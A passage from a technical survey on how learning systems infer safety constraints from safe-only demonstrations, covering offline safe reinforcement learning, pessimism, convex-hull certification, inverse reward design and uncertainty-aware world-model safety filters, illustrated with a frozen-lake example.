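One detour may not be enough either, because it may not show which part of the avoided route is dangerous, and the walker may have taken it for some other reason. The learner needs about 6,300 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three detours around a one-in-1,000 hazard. If the lake has 100 such hazards, all independent, about five will still be undetected after 3,000 tasks. The learner needs about 7,600 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one detour around every hazard.

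As long as the learner's tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators', it will rarely have reason to approach a hazard if they rarely did. If a task gives reason to approach the hazard with probability p, the chance that n demonstrations miss it and the learner's next task leads into it is p(1 − p)^n. For 1,000 demonstrations, this is never more than about 1 in 2,700 for any p. The risk adds up with use, though. If p is 1 in 1,000, there is a 23 per cent chance that 1,000 demonstrations miss the hazard and the learner runs into it at least once in its first 1,000 tasks.

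This protection disappears when the tasks change. Suppose a hazard lay on the best route in one of every 1,000 demonstrated tasks, but lies on the best route in one of every ten new tasks. The chance that 1,000 demonstrations missed it is still 37 per cent, so the chance of running into it on the next task is 3.7 per cent, a hundred times higher than before. If no demonstrated task led through the bay, no number of demonstrations would have revealed the hazard.

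This can happen even when the destinations stay the same. If a robot goes to the same huts as people but moves faster over deep snow than they do, its quickest route may now be across the bay.

### What the learner can be sure of

A learner can also leave some places undecided. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study how this applies to rewards when the learner has only a fixed dataset. They start from the set of all rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. To check whether a reward belongs to this set, the learner has to compare the demonstrator's actions with other possible actions, which requires knowing where those lead. If the data do not cover those other actions, the learner cannot recover the set exactly, even from infinitely many trajectories.

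Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the set from both sides. They consider every world that agrees with the data. The inner set contains the rewards that explain the demonstrations in all of these worlds, and the outer set contains those that explain them in at least one. The true set always lies between the two, and they prove that these are the tightest bounds anyone can learn from the data.

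With a limited number of trajectories, even the covered part of the world is uncertain. The PIRLO algorithm therefore allows for a range of worlds close to the one it estimates. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, so that the true set lies between them with high probability. The algorithm then confirms each proposed reward, rules it out or leaves it undecided.

We can sort the squares of the lake in the same way, by whether they are dangerous on all, only some, or none of the maps that fit the footprints. Chou and colleagues' solver already finds the squares that are dangerous on all of these maps. The squares people have walked on are dangerous on none of them, and the squares in the bay are dangerous on only some.

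The number of trajectories needed to find out which actions the demonstrator ever takes depends on the rarest of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, Lazzati and colleagues' bound is

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair the demonstrator uses, and δ is the accepted probability of missing something. For ρ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to 2,995, the same number as in the calculation for rare hazards. In both cases, the learner is waiting for an event that happens once in a thousand trials.

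A learner with data from only one demonstrator, who always acts the same way in the same situation, faces a further restriction that Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". Suppose a walker passes a soup stall near the jetty without stopping. He may like soup but not want to be late. The learner can confirm this explanation only if it knows that stopping for soup delays the walk. If nobody in the data ever stops, the learner cannot rule out that stopping there leads straight to the huts, in which case a walker who liked soup should have stopped.

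The learner can be sure of a reward only if it gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. The learner can therefore never confirm that someone gave up something now for something later. Lazzati and colleagues note that this makes inferring a reward little better than copying the demonstrator.

This also affects detours, which are evidence of danger only if the learner knows where the untaken route leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even a little of this knowledge helps. If the learner knows where one untaken action leads, and the demonstrator's action leads somewhere else, then at least one reward function that the learner can be sure of gives the untaken action a higher immediate reward than the demonstrator's.

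Their 2025 paper replaces the strict test with a measure of how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour under a given reward. When the data leave the world uncertain, the learner reports the smallest and largest shortfalls consistent with the data, which are 0 and 1 in the three-state example. A learner that accepts rewards with a small worst-case shortfall, rather than only those with none, can also consider explanations in which the demonstrator gave up an immediate reward, though some of those explanations may be slightly wrong.

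## Acting safely from a fixed dataset with no accidents in it

A learner that cannot tell whether the north bay is dangerous can still stay out of it. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed dataset with no further trials. Researchers have to build in this caution because the program otherwise tends to favour the actions it knows least about.

### Why untried actions look attractive

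Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward that follows if the program takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. For each recorded step from s to a next state s′ with reward r, they move Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The dataset contains the step from s to s′, but it may have no example of the action that wins the maximum. A neural network then has to extrapolate its value from other states and actions.

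Some extrapolated values are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 6.5, so it will often beat a familiar action whose true value is 6. The inflated value then spreads to the states that lead there. A program that could experiment would try the action, get less than the estimate and correct it, but an offline program can't make that correction.

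On the lake, the network's reward estimate might be correct, because stepping onto the patch does bring a walker closer to the huts. But the network would wrongly treat the ice there like the ice elsewhere.

### Measuring coverage

The *concentrability coefficient* measures how far a new policy departs from the data:

C = max over all (s, a) of d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

Here d_new is the share of its steps that the new policy would spend taking action a in state s, and d_data is the share of recorded steps that do so. A policy that behaves exactly like the data has C = 1. If a policy would spend 10 per cent of its steps on a state-action pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, C is at least 10. In typical guarantees the error scales as √(C/n) for n recorded steps, so a policy with C = 10 needs ten times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same accuracy.

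If the new policy enters a square without footprints, the denominator is zero, so C is infinite and the guarantee is empty. More walks along the old routes do not help. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that these coefficients do not depend on the reward. A designer therefore cannot fix poor coverage by changing the reward. C is also infinite for a harmless shortcut that nobody happened to take, just as it is for thin ice.

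### What the program usually receives

Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on cost to this problem, but its datasets normally contain much more than safe demonstrations. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard benchmark, DSRL, which is built from more than 75,000 trajectories in 38 simulated tasks. In some tasks a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and in others a car drives through traffic. Every step is recorded with a reward and a cost. To get a mixture of careful and reckless behaviour, the researchers trained their demonstrators under different cost limits, then removed trajectories whose total reward and cost were too close to those of others.

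Chemingui and colleagues still used DSRL in 2025, as did *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some related methods explicitly require examples of accidents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) train their program partly on demonstrations that deliberately break the constraint, so it can learn where the limits are.

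Chemingui and colleagues' method shows how a program uses the recorded costs. It replaces each recorded reward r with

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

where c is the recorded cost, κ is the total cost allowed and λ is the penalty weight. An ordinary offline method then learns from the adjusted rewards. As in Kim and colleagues' game, λ tends to rise if the resulting policy costs too much.

### When every recorded cost is zero

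One of DSRL's filters removes trajectories within a chosen range of costs and rewards. If someone used it to remove every trajectory with any cost, the remaining data would be safe-only, and c would be zero in every row. The adjusted reward would become

r′ = r + λ(1 − γ)κ

Every step now gets the same bonus, or none if the allowed cost κ is zero. In a task with no fixed end, this does not change which policy is best. So whatever the penalty weight, the program chooses the policy it would have chosen without a safety limit.

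A separate network that predicts cost has the same problem. It can match every training example by predicting zero everywhere. The true cost function fits the examples equally well, but zero is simpler to learn. On the lake, the program would then predict zero cost for both the straight walk and the detour, and send the walker across the patch. A user who checked the predicted cost beforehand would see no warning.

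The methods in the earlier sections solve this problem by inferring where the dangers are from the reward that others passed up. Pessimism is simpler. It means assuming the worst about anything the data do not cover, without trying to find out whether it is dangerous. Researchers have applied it to single actions, states and whole policies.

### Keeping to the actions in safe data

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, warn that a program trained without any unsafe steps can wrongly treat untried actions as safe and overrate them. Their method begins with a *behaviour policy*, π_b, which gives the probability of each action and visits only safe states. It need not be good at the task, but its actions must vary somewhat. A designer who knows which actions are unsafe can write this policy by hand. Otherwise, a network learns it by imitating a safe dataset, which is the case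 relevant to this section.

The method replaces the maximum in the training target with a weighted average:

r + γ α ln Σ π_b(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)

The sum covers all actions, and α sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the behaviour policy. In the final policy, each action's probability is proportional to π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α). Lim and colleagues also mix a little uniform randomness into π_b so that no action has zero probability, which keeps the formulas well defined.

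Suppose all walkers take the detour at a fork, and the added randomness gives the detour a probability of 0.99 and the straight route 0.01. The network estimates the detour's value at 9 and the straight route's at 10. With α = 1, the training target values the fork at about 9.02 instead of 10, so the straight route's higher estimate has very little effect on the values of earlier states. The final policy goes straight 2.7 per cent of the time. With α = 0.1, it does so 99.6 per cent of the time. The method therefore discourages the untried route, but the policy can still choose it if its estimated value is high enough. Even 2.7 per cent is far too often for thin ice, since after 26 walks the program would more likely than not have crossed it at least once.

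Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a 16-square lake with holes in it. Learning only from safe behaviour, both their method and ordinary Q-learning outperformed the behaviour policy, and theirs learned faster and more steadily. But extrapolation does little harm in this test. The values are stored in a table, so untried steps keep their starting value of zero. In the standard version of the game, falling into a hole also earns zero, so ordinary Q-learning does not overvalue steps into holes.

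The second test, CartPole, requires a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the program could only choose between separate actions, the new method reached the best possible score, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. When the program could apply any amount of force and had to learn the behaviour policy from a dataset, the new method scored low, and some competing methods did better because they extrapolated.

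Lim and colleagues describe the low-scoring policies as safe but too conservative, because the pole's largest angle was small. These policies are hard to call safe, however, because an episode in standard CartPole scores low only if it ends early, which happens when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. A program can stay close to its estimate of safe behaviour and still fail if the estimate is poor.

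### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, applies pessimism to states. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell demonstrated states from the states that the program visits. For each state it returns φ(s), the estimated probability that the state came from the demonstrations. The program then learns from the mixed reward

φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × ln φ(s)

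In a state that looks familiar, with φ = 0.99, the program gets almost exactly the task reward. In an unfamiliar state, with φ = 0.01 and a task reward of 1, the total is about −4.5. The method also matches each unfamiliar state to a demonstrated one and uses the demonstrated state's value to cap the unfamiliar state's value. Without this cap, a large reward further along the route could outweigh the penalty.

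Because the penalty depends on the state, an action that leads back to familiar states scores better than one that leads further from them. This gives the program a way to recover from a mistake even in a situation nobody demonstrated, where a rule about copying actions would not help.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people steering simulated robots with a keyboard. They collected 40 trajectories for each of four tasks, all with no safety violations. They compared SafeQIL with a standard program trained only to maximize reward.

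| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | Cost with no safety method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 11.4 | 5.3 | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 392.2 |
| Drive to the right button | 14.1 | −3.8 | 70.1 | 299.3 |
| Push an object to a goal | 7.5 | −0.6 | 57.2 | 245.4 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30 to 93 per cent. But people had a cost of zero in all four tasks and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of them. A method that explicitly infers a constraint did better than SafeQIL in the circling task, with a cost of 5.5 and nearly the same reward, but earned much less reward in the button and pushing tasks.

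When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the penalty for unfamiliar states in the first task, the cost rose to 45. When they instead removed the part that trains the values directly on the demonstrations, the cost fell to 8.4, but the reward also fell, to −3.7. The program then had too much caution and too little guidance, so it avoided most hazards but no longer did the task.

SafeQIL is not fully offline because, like the training loop described earlier, it needs trials. Its program takes a million steps in the simulator, which provide the discriminator's examples of unfamiliar states.

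### Mixing demonstrated behaviours

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take a more geometric approach with a method called CoCoRL. They describe each policy by a list of numbers, f(π), which gives the average total of each of several features over a trajectory. In driving, the features might include speed, or how often the car leaves the road. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of these features, so that a policy's expected cost is

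J(π) = φ · f(π)

where φ now stands for the unknown weights. If the states and actions are few enough to list, this assumption costs nothing, because the features can simply be how often a policy uses each state-action pair.

Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ are both safe, so each has a cost of at most d. Take any third policy whose features are a mixture of theirs, with a share w from the first and 1 − w from the second. Its cost is

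J = wJ(π₁) + (1 − w)J(π₂) ≤ wd + (1 − w)d = d

The mixture is therefore safe too. The same argument works for any number of constraints and demonstrators, even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks. The learner does not need φ, d or the demonstrators' goals. The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, and CoCoRL searches the hull for the policy that earns the most reward on a new task.

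The lake can be divided into bare ice, snow-covered ice and reeds. The two features are the shares of a walk spent on bare ice and on snow-covered ice. One walker's shares are (0.2, 0.6) and another's are (0.6, 0.2), so both spend the remaining 0.2 among the reeds. A walk with shares (0.4, 0.4) is halfway between them, so it is in the hull and CoCoRL certifies it as safe.

A walk with shares (0.1, 0.1) is outside the hull, although both shares are lower than either walker's and the walk may look more cautious. It spends 80 per cent of its time among the reeds. A rule limiting time there to 20 per cent of a walk would allow both demonstrations and forbid this walk. The learner does not know whether such a rule exists, so it cannot certify the walk.

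The certificate for (0.4, 0.4) is reliable only if the features capture what makes a route dangerous. If the danger is one thin patch within the bare ice, the cost depends on exactly where people walk, and a new route with the right shares could cross the patch. With one feature for every possible step, the certificate would be sound, but the hull would contain only policies that keep to existing footprints.

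### Why no larger set is certain to be safe

Lindner and colleagues show (Corollary 1) that the hull is the largest set of policies a learner can guarantee is safe. For any policy outside it, there is some combination of rewards and constraints under which every demonstrator's behaviour is optimal but that policy is unsafe.

For the proof, suppose the true rule permits exactly the policies in the hull, which are the mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. All the demonstrators then obey the rule, and any policy outside the hull breaks it. If the rewards are unknown, the demonstrators might have been indifferent among all the permitted policies, which would make everything they did optimal.

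If the demonstrators were optimal, knowing their rewards would not enlarge the guaranteed set. Each chose the best of all the safe policies, and the hull contains only safe policies, so each choice is also the best in the hull. Their choices are therefore still consistent with the strict rule that only policies in the hull are safe. A learner can use a known reward to help prove that an untaken route is dangerous, as in Chou and colleagues' method, but not to prove that one is safe.

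### Safe driving at a junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on demonstrations by programs driving through a simulated four-way junction. The programs had different destinations and driving styles but the same constraints, including limits on speed and distance to other cars. In one test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones.

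CoCoRL drove safely in all the tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. Programs that inferred only a reward usually avoided crashes, but they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. A program that stored the demonstrators' policies and picked the best one for the task at hand did well only when the task and surroundings stayed the same. It had no policy for driving straight, and its policies became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

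When CoCoRL found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and waited, which scored zero. This happened mostly when there were few demonstrations and the hull was small. The researchers supplied this fallback because they knew waiting there was safe. A learner on the ice might not have a safe place to stop, and footprints would not show whether the ice can hold someone standing still for an hour.

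### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic learner stays out of the north bay whether the ice there is solid or deadly. It does not learn which, so it cannot draw a map showing others where the ice is dangerous.

Treating all unvisited ice as equally bad can also discard evidence. Suppose a crack closes the usual detour, leaving only one route across the patch and another through the bay. The footprints are evidence against the patch but not against the bay. A learner that treats both as equally bad has no reason to prefer the bay, but one that has inferred a constraint does.

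Kim and colleagues objected earlier that a learner which only mixes behaviours it has seen could do very badly on a new task. This objection applies directly to CoCoRL.

Lindner and colleagues prove that this shortfall disappears with enough variety. They assume that the demonstrators' rewards and the new task's reward come from the same distribution, that rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that each demonstrator is optimal. The truly safe policies then form a shape with flat sides and corners, and for every reward at least one corner is a best choice. Once the learner has seen the best corner for the new task, it can do as well as someone who knows the constraints. With N corners, the chance of falling short is at most δ after

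k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

demonstrators. For δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,060 demonstrators for 10 corners and 15,200 for 100. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. Lindner and colleagues also prove a version for demonstrators who are only approximately optimal.

Like Kim and colleagues' guarantee, this reply covers only new tasks that resemble the old ones. The objection still holds for the first hut across the bay. In that case, caution reduces the learner's reward but does not make the learner less safe, which is a better failure than the all-zero cost model's.

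### How much data is enough

Too few demonstrations can make a cautious program useless. Quessy and colleagues studied simulated robots that learn a safe set from recorded data, then practise while trying to stay inside it. In a task where the robot had to steer around a block, it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. The same happened with fewer than 50 in a task with a narrow passage between two chambers. The robots often failed to reach the goal at first, and each failure shrank the safe set, until in one case it was practically empty and the robot stayed at the start.

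Discarding recent episodes with poor results kept the safe set open, and the robot in the first task could then learn from 25 demonstrations. The data included deliberate violations, so these robots had more information about danger than a learner with only safe data would have.

More data does not always help, though. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL on 40, 80, 160 and 320 human demonstrations. The average cost was 34, 30, 34 and 44 in the goal task, and 57, 58, 100 and 77 in the pushing task. They suspect that the person at the keyboard changed strategy over several days and took conflicting actions in similar states. The extra data clearly did not make the robots reliably safer, but the evidence that it did harm is weak, because each result comes from only three training runs and the runs differed widely.

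The hull also needs a lot of data if the learner has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from recordings. With 200 demonstrators, ten features, five constraints and γ = 0.9, Lindner and colleagues' formula requires nearly 50,000 recordings of each demonstrator for 95 per cent confidence that no policy in the hull exceeds a cost limit by more than 0.1. Halving the permitted excess would quadruple that number. Their driving results show that far fewer recordings can be enough in practice, but without the guarantee.

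A program can also adjust its caution to the amount of data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on a method that changes an existing policy only where the data contain enough examples, and otherwise keeps the old probabilities. They add a shield, which removes actions that might lead to an unsafe state too often. For an outcome of an action recorded N times, the shield allows an error of

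√(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

in its estimated probability, where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.28 after 50 examples and 0.028 after 5,000. If a step slipped sideways in 5 of 50 recorded cases, the shield has to allow for slips as often as 38 per cent of the time. In most of the tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies, and it improved performance most when data were scarce. But it has to know in advance which states are unsafe, which is exactly what the newcomer lacks.

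Pessimism about unvisited squares also does not protect the learner if, as in the earlier example, people who fell in left no complete trail. The danger is then on a square that has footprints, which the learner treats as safe.

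## Recognising dangers of a kind never demonstrated

To predict whether the north bay is dangerous, rather than just avoid it, a learner needs something that connects places nobody has visited with those in its data. The simplest connection is a shared feature.

### Slope instead of position

If people avoid steep ground in one valley, a learner can guess that steep ground is dangerous in the next. In the slope experiment by Chou and colleagues, the hidden rule forbade any slope of 0.05 (a rise of 5 cm per metre) or more. The learner divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into steps of 0.005. It then used the better routes that had not been taken to infer which slopes were forbidden, rather than which places were, as it usually would.

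One demonstration can be enough to identify a dangerous slope because many places have the same slope. Suppose the demonstrator crosses ground with slopes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and a faster untaken route crosses different ground with slopes of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. If danger is tied to location, any part of the untaken route could be dangerous. But if only slope matters, the demonstrator has shown that 0.03 and 0.04 are safe everywhere, so the danger must be the slope of 0.06.

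This reasoning assumes that the safety of the ground depends only on slope, and in the same way in both valleys. If the next valley is icy, the robot may slip on a slope of 0.03 that the learner has classified as safe. The learner also needed a complete slope map, which the researchers supplied.

Even with the right feature, the learned limit can be too strict. If the learner checks an untaken route only at intervals, it can miss a short steep stretch and wrongly conclude that a gentler slope nearby is dangerous. Chou and colleagues show that this error is at most L × d, where L is the most the slope can change per metre and d is the furthest the robot can travel during the altered part of the route. With L = 0.002 and d = 10 m, the learned limit could be as low as 0.03 when the true limit is 0.05.

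### Steep and wet

A learner can't tell which of two features others are avoiding if the two always occur together. If all the steep ground in the first valley is wet, and all the wet ground is steep, walkers who avoid it could be avoiding steep ground, wet ground, ground that is either, or only ground that is both. These four rules exclude the same places in that valley but different places in the next one.

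| Ground in the next valley | No steep ground | No wet ground | Nothing both steep and wet | Nothing steep or wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and dry | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Flat and wet | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Steep and wet | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Scobee and Sastry's method can infer bans on features as well as on places. It scores each ban by the probability of the routes it removes. If 80 per cent of walkers would otherwise cross the steep, wet ground, a ban on steep ground and a ban on wet ground score the same because each removes the same routes. Once the method adopts one ban, the other removes nothing more, so the method never adds it. The program's tie-breaking rule therefore determines which ban the learner applies in the next valley.

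Unlike more walks in the first valley, a single walk across steep, dry ground would help, because it would eliminate the first and last rules in the table.

The same scoring favours broad bans over narrow ones. A ban on a feature removes every route that a ban on one square with that feature would remove, and often others too. If people go round a hole in a pine wood, and nobody walks among the other pines, the method can ban pines.

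The thin ice on the lake is a harder case because it looks like the ice around it, so the newcomer can see nothing there that would help them find the next spring.

### Lava that was missing from training

A slope limit doesn't protect against a new kind of danger. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never thought about, and it may drive straight in if it follows her reward literally.

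Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and only for the kind of world she had in mind:

1. The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training world.
2. It considers many possible true rewards and works out how likely Alice would have been to write her reward under each of them.
3. The training world contains no lava, so true rewards that differ only in how they value lava make the written reward equally likely.
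4. The robot's uncertainty about lava therefore stays as large as it was at the start.
5. The robot plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible.

The formula behind the second step is

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w · φ)

where φ lists how much of each terrain the robot would cross in the training world if it followed the written reward, w gives the true value of each terrain, and β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. The lava entry in φ is zero, so the value of lava is multiplied by zero and has no effect.

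The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations with the averages in φ. Footprints from a world without lava leave a learner just as uncertain about lava as Alice's reward does.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, though. Suppose every step has a value of −1, and a step on lava adds an unknown value of −10, 0 or 10, all equally likely.

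| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one of them on lava | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Eight steps round the lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average drives across the lava, while one that plans for the worst case goes round.

Worst-case planning depends on where zero is set on the scale. The program could just as well record the lava route as 0 and the detour as −1, since the difference between them is the same. But the unknown value would then apply to the detour, whose worst case would be −18, while the lava route would be certain to score −5. The robot would therefore cross the lava because it seemed safer. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure each route against a reference. The average behaviour in training worked best as the reference, so the robot needs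 to know what is normal in order to avoid unfamiliar dangers.

In simulated grid worlds where about 5 per cent of the test map was lava, robots that did not take the reward literally entered the lava less often than robots that did. They did so even when the designer had provided no feature for lava and the robots received only 50 raw measurements of each square. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for anything else, so it could label lava as a target before the planner could detect anything unusual.

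Another of their experiments resembles the steep and wet problem. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but in the test some squares registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as such on both sensors. In the valley, a learner with this approach would follow the strictest of the four rules and avoid anything steep or wet.

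A robot that avoids everything new also misses good things, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a giant pot of gold. The approach also relies on new dangers looking different from what the learner knows. A newcomer who followed it would avoid a new footbridge, but would walk across ordinary-looking ice where a spring had just opened underneath.

### High uncertainty as a hazard

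*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies a similar caution to robots that rely on cameras. Its safety filter, UNISafe, uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. Several smaller networks, each trained from a different random starting point, learn the same prediction task. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar actions and to differ for unfamiliar ones. UNISafe treats a large difference as a failure, like a collision, and overrides the robot's planned action before the failure becomes unavoidable.

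Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement using recorded trajectories that they kept out of training. Each trajectory gets a score near the top of its own uncertainty values. With 99 trajectories and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it can't guarantee how many dangers the filter will catch, because the calculation uses no examples of danger.

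In one of their tests, a simulated car had to stay within a band, and the learner received only safe data, consisting of 1,000 trajectories that never left the band. The unsafe states in the table include those where the car was still inside the band but could no longer turn in time to stay within it.

| What counts as a hazard | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
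| Disagreement above the calibrated threshold | 95% | 7% |
| The same, with the threshold 0.3 higher | 43% | 2% |
| The same, with the threshold 0.3 lower | 96% | 15% |
| A predicted state that looks unfamiliar | 56% | 1% |

The last method did badly because a world model often predicts a familiar-looking result for an unfamiliar action. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the car drives into a danger zone missing from the data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. The networks' disagreement about the action is a better warning than how the predicted result looks.

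The 95 per cent figure is impressive for a learner that had never seen a failure. But the filter flags any unfamiliar place, dangerous or not, so the low false-alarm rate implies that the 1,000 trajectories covered most of the safe area.

The result was weaker on a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41 per cent of trials with no filter, 28 per cent with a filter trained only on successes, and 20 per cent with the full method, which also learned from failures. Seo and colleagues conclude that successes alone are not enough in complex settings. However, the arm completed the task safely almost equally often with the two filters, in 71 and 72 per cent of trials, so the full method mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts.

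### Confident mistakes

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated course. A car on the patch moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, so the uncertainty score was no higher inside the patch than outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

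In the same researchers' tests with a robot arm, UNISafe had the opposite problem and raised too many alarms. The arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but its alarms often stalled the arm before it could finish.

Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes next and becomes more cautious as the error grows. On the slippery patch, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time. This works only if a surprise comes before the harm, as when a walker hears the ice crack in time to turn back.

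A model's uncertainty can also fall as it predicts further ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks. They started it in unfamiliar states and let it predict 50 steps without new observations. Its uncertainty was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even though the predicted body positions were moving further from the true ones. The predictions appeared to drift back towards situations common in training. The model also overestimated the rewards.

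It is as if the newcomer imagined stepping onto the thin ice and, a few steps later, being back on the usual path to the huts. A filter that checked only the end of that imagined walk would detect nothing unusual.

### Predicting the accident itself

A reliable world model could predict that the ice will break, as well as signal that something is unfamiliar. But world models are least reliable where nobody went, because training corrects only their errors on recorded steps. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how these errors build up. The model compresses an observation, predicts the next compressed state, and turns that state back into an image. It learns all three operations from a limited range of states and actions, and an error in an early operation carries over to the later ones.

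Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result about data in which every situation appears with only one action. Let f(x, a) be any model that predicts success from a situation x and an action a, and let π(x) be the action that demonstrators take in x. Now define a second model that ignores the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The two models give the same prediction for every recorded example, so they fit the data equally well. At the fork on the lake, everyone takes the detour and everyone arrives. Both "people who take the detour arrive" and "people who reach the fork arrive" fit these observations, but the second also predicts that someone who goes straight across the patch will arrive.

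The proof shows only that a model could ignore the action, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a trained network does, using a robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. The model had learned from a large robot dataset, and the researchers then adapted it to the scene using only successful demonstrations. They gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real robot. In 65 cases, its predicted final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

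The distance measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. On a separate set of 15 failing sequences, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while human raters classed 8 that way. By the raters' count, the model still predicted success for about half of the failing actions. Further training on successful demonstrations did not fix this. Over two evaluations, the distance measure still classed 27 of 30 predictions for failing actions as successes, compared with 10 of 30 for models that had also trained on failures.

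A model that rarely predicts success for failing actions may still be unable to distinguish them from successful ones. On one group of simulated tasks, a released model gave high success values to only 2.5 per cent of failing sequences, but it also classed 99.7 per cent of successful ones as failures.

### Adding simulated failures

Researchers can produce the missing accidents in a simulator. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, first tested five pretrained world models on simulated clips of a robot grasping objects, some of which it pushed, tilted or dropped. They compared the models' predictions of the objects' motion with those of a baseline that repeated the first frame. The best model's error was 10.4 per cent lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

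A lack of failures in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Cosmos3 Nano, one of the five, had an error only 9 per cent higher on clips related to failures than on the others. It was poor at predicting how objects move even when nothing went wrong.

Zhao and colleagues then took successful simulated grasps and changed the gripper's position, its angle or the moment it closed. The resulting dataset had about 62,000 simulated trajectories, about 13,600 of which involved failures. Training Cosmos3 Nano on segments from this dataset, with extra attention to the objects and points of contact, reduced its error by 28.2 per cent. The error fell by 35 per cent for objects not in the new training data, so the model had learned something more general than how particular objects fall.

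DreamDojo, another of the models, became better at predicting the gripper's movement, but its error for the objects rose by 21 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' tests on real videos measured image quality rather than object motion, so the slight improvement in Cosmos3 Nano's predictions for real failures is weaker evidence that it can predict real accidents.

This approach works only if the simulator contains the danger and represents it well enough. Zhao and colleagues' simulator could produce a slipping object because its physics already covered contact and movement. Similarly, a driving simulator could generate a rare skid on an icy bend only if its designer had included ice and specified how tyres grip it. If Alice had built a simulator instead of writing a reward, she would have left the lava out of that too.

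### Knowledge from outside the demonstrations

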